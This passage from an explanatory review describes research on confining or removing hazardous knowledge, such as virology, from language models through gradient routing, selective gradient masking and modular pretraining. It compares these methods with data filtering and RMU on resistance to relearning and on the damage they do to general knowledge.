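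These results also don't settle whether editing can remove knowledge of a whole field. The researchers knew every question they wanted the model to refuse, and tested it on those questions and rewordings of them. AlphaEdit coped well with rewording, with its score on forgotten facts rising only from 0.08 to 0.14. But nobody has a list of every virology question a model should refuse, and teaching it 40 refusals gives it little guidance about which others to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues limit their claims to individual pieces of knowledge.

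### Giving the knowledge a place during training

If hazardous knowledge has no convenient location in a finished model, a developer can try to create one during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which parts of a model learn from which texts. LACUNA later used a version of this idea to place its profiles.

In ordinary training, the program works out the gradient by passing an error signal backwards through the model. Gradient routing multiplies that signal by a number that depends on the text. For a part of the model *v* and a text *z*, the routed gradient is

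$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

where *u* runs over the parts that receive *v*'s output. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no signal passes back along that connection. Suppose *v* feeds two parts, which send back 0.3 and 0.5. The ordinary gradient is 0.8, but with α set to 1 and 0 it is 0.3. The model still reads the whole text and makes its prediction as usual, and only what it learns from the text is restricted.

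To use this for unlearning, Cloud and colleagues add extra units to some layers, steer learning from the forget set into those units, and delete them after training. A few steps of fine-tuning on retained text then repair the damage from the deletion. They tried this with a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland.

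When all the forget stories were labelled correctly, filtering them out of the training data worked best. Gradient routing was about as robust as RMU after adjusting for the general damage it did. When only some of the stories were labelled, gradient routing removed the target knowledge better than filtering did, both before and after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. However, the model did worse on other stories, and this decline grew with the amount of text routed.

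They attribute the advantage with incomplete labels to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra units have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from, so the knowledge keeps collecting in the same place. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one number in a model's activations, and that number also came to represent related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

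In a test close to WMDP, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 common words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those units badly damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology forget set and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief training on web text to repair the damage, then 20 steps of retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value for biology but only 0.03 above it for web text.

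A rise of 0.18 means that the model gave the right next token about 17% less probability on average. The rise was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed words, so the effect had spread beyond them. But relearning from two documents is a mild test, and a rise of this size is far from a complete loss of virology knowledge.

### What confinement costs

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking, the version that Wybitul and colleagues later used in their entanglement experiment. The original method blocks the error signal inside the model, which disturbs what earlier layers learn. It also lets the forget set change an MLP's second matrix, the one ROME edits. The new version avoids both problems by computing all gradients normally, then discarding a forget-set text's gradients for the unreserved weights. After training,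 the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The main reason to prefer this to filtering is that labels are unreliable. According to Shilov and colleagues, when a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used to find hazardous biology is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who filters therefore has to discard many useful texts or let some dangerous ones through.

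They measured this leakage by training a model on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the model learned as much from this text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% as many. Leakage stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering removes only labelled text, so the model would learn from all the unlabelled text. However, English and Spanish are unusually easy to separate, and dangerous virology shares far more with useful virology than one language does with another.

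The second experiment removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, a setup that Wybitul and colleagues later reused. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which left out the biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. They measured how many fine-tuning steps each model needed to match the ordinary model's performance on biology. They also measured the damage to other knowledge in terms of training computation. Damage of 5% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same performance with 5% less computation, and negative damage means that the model improved.

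| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Cost, general knowledge | Cost, related sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 5% | 38% |
| Weak filter | 325 | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | −15% | 67% |
| RMU | 50 | – | – |

Masking lasted seven times as long as RMU and preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter. The filters improved general knowledge because the computation they saved went to training on other subjects.

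The weak filter looks better here because it resisted relearning almost as long as masking did and harmed knowledge of the related sciences much less. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge at first, but part of its resistance to relearning may come from the masked model being somewhat worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with weakly filtered models stopped early to match its general performance, the difference disappeared in the later stages of relearning.

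Shilov and colleagues reply that tests on small models make filtering look better than it would at larger scale. A frontier model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses, and masking would then have the advantage. This is plausible, but their own models were too small to test it, or even to give meaningful scores on WMDP. They also expect their method to share filtering's weakness when users supply the missing information in the prompt.

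By July 2026 the idea had been applied to models with 5 billion weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, which trains removable modules for subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Switching off a module produced a model close to one trained on data with that subject filtered out, at all sizes tested from 50 million weights up. One training run produced a model that could be switched between five combinations of abilities, at a fifth of the cost of training a separate filtered model for each.

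That would make structured access more practical, since a provider could switch on the virology module for a vetted vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. A developer releasing the weights publicly could delete the module first. The developer has to decide which subjects need a module before training begins, and the method can't help with a model trained without one.
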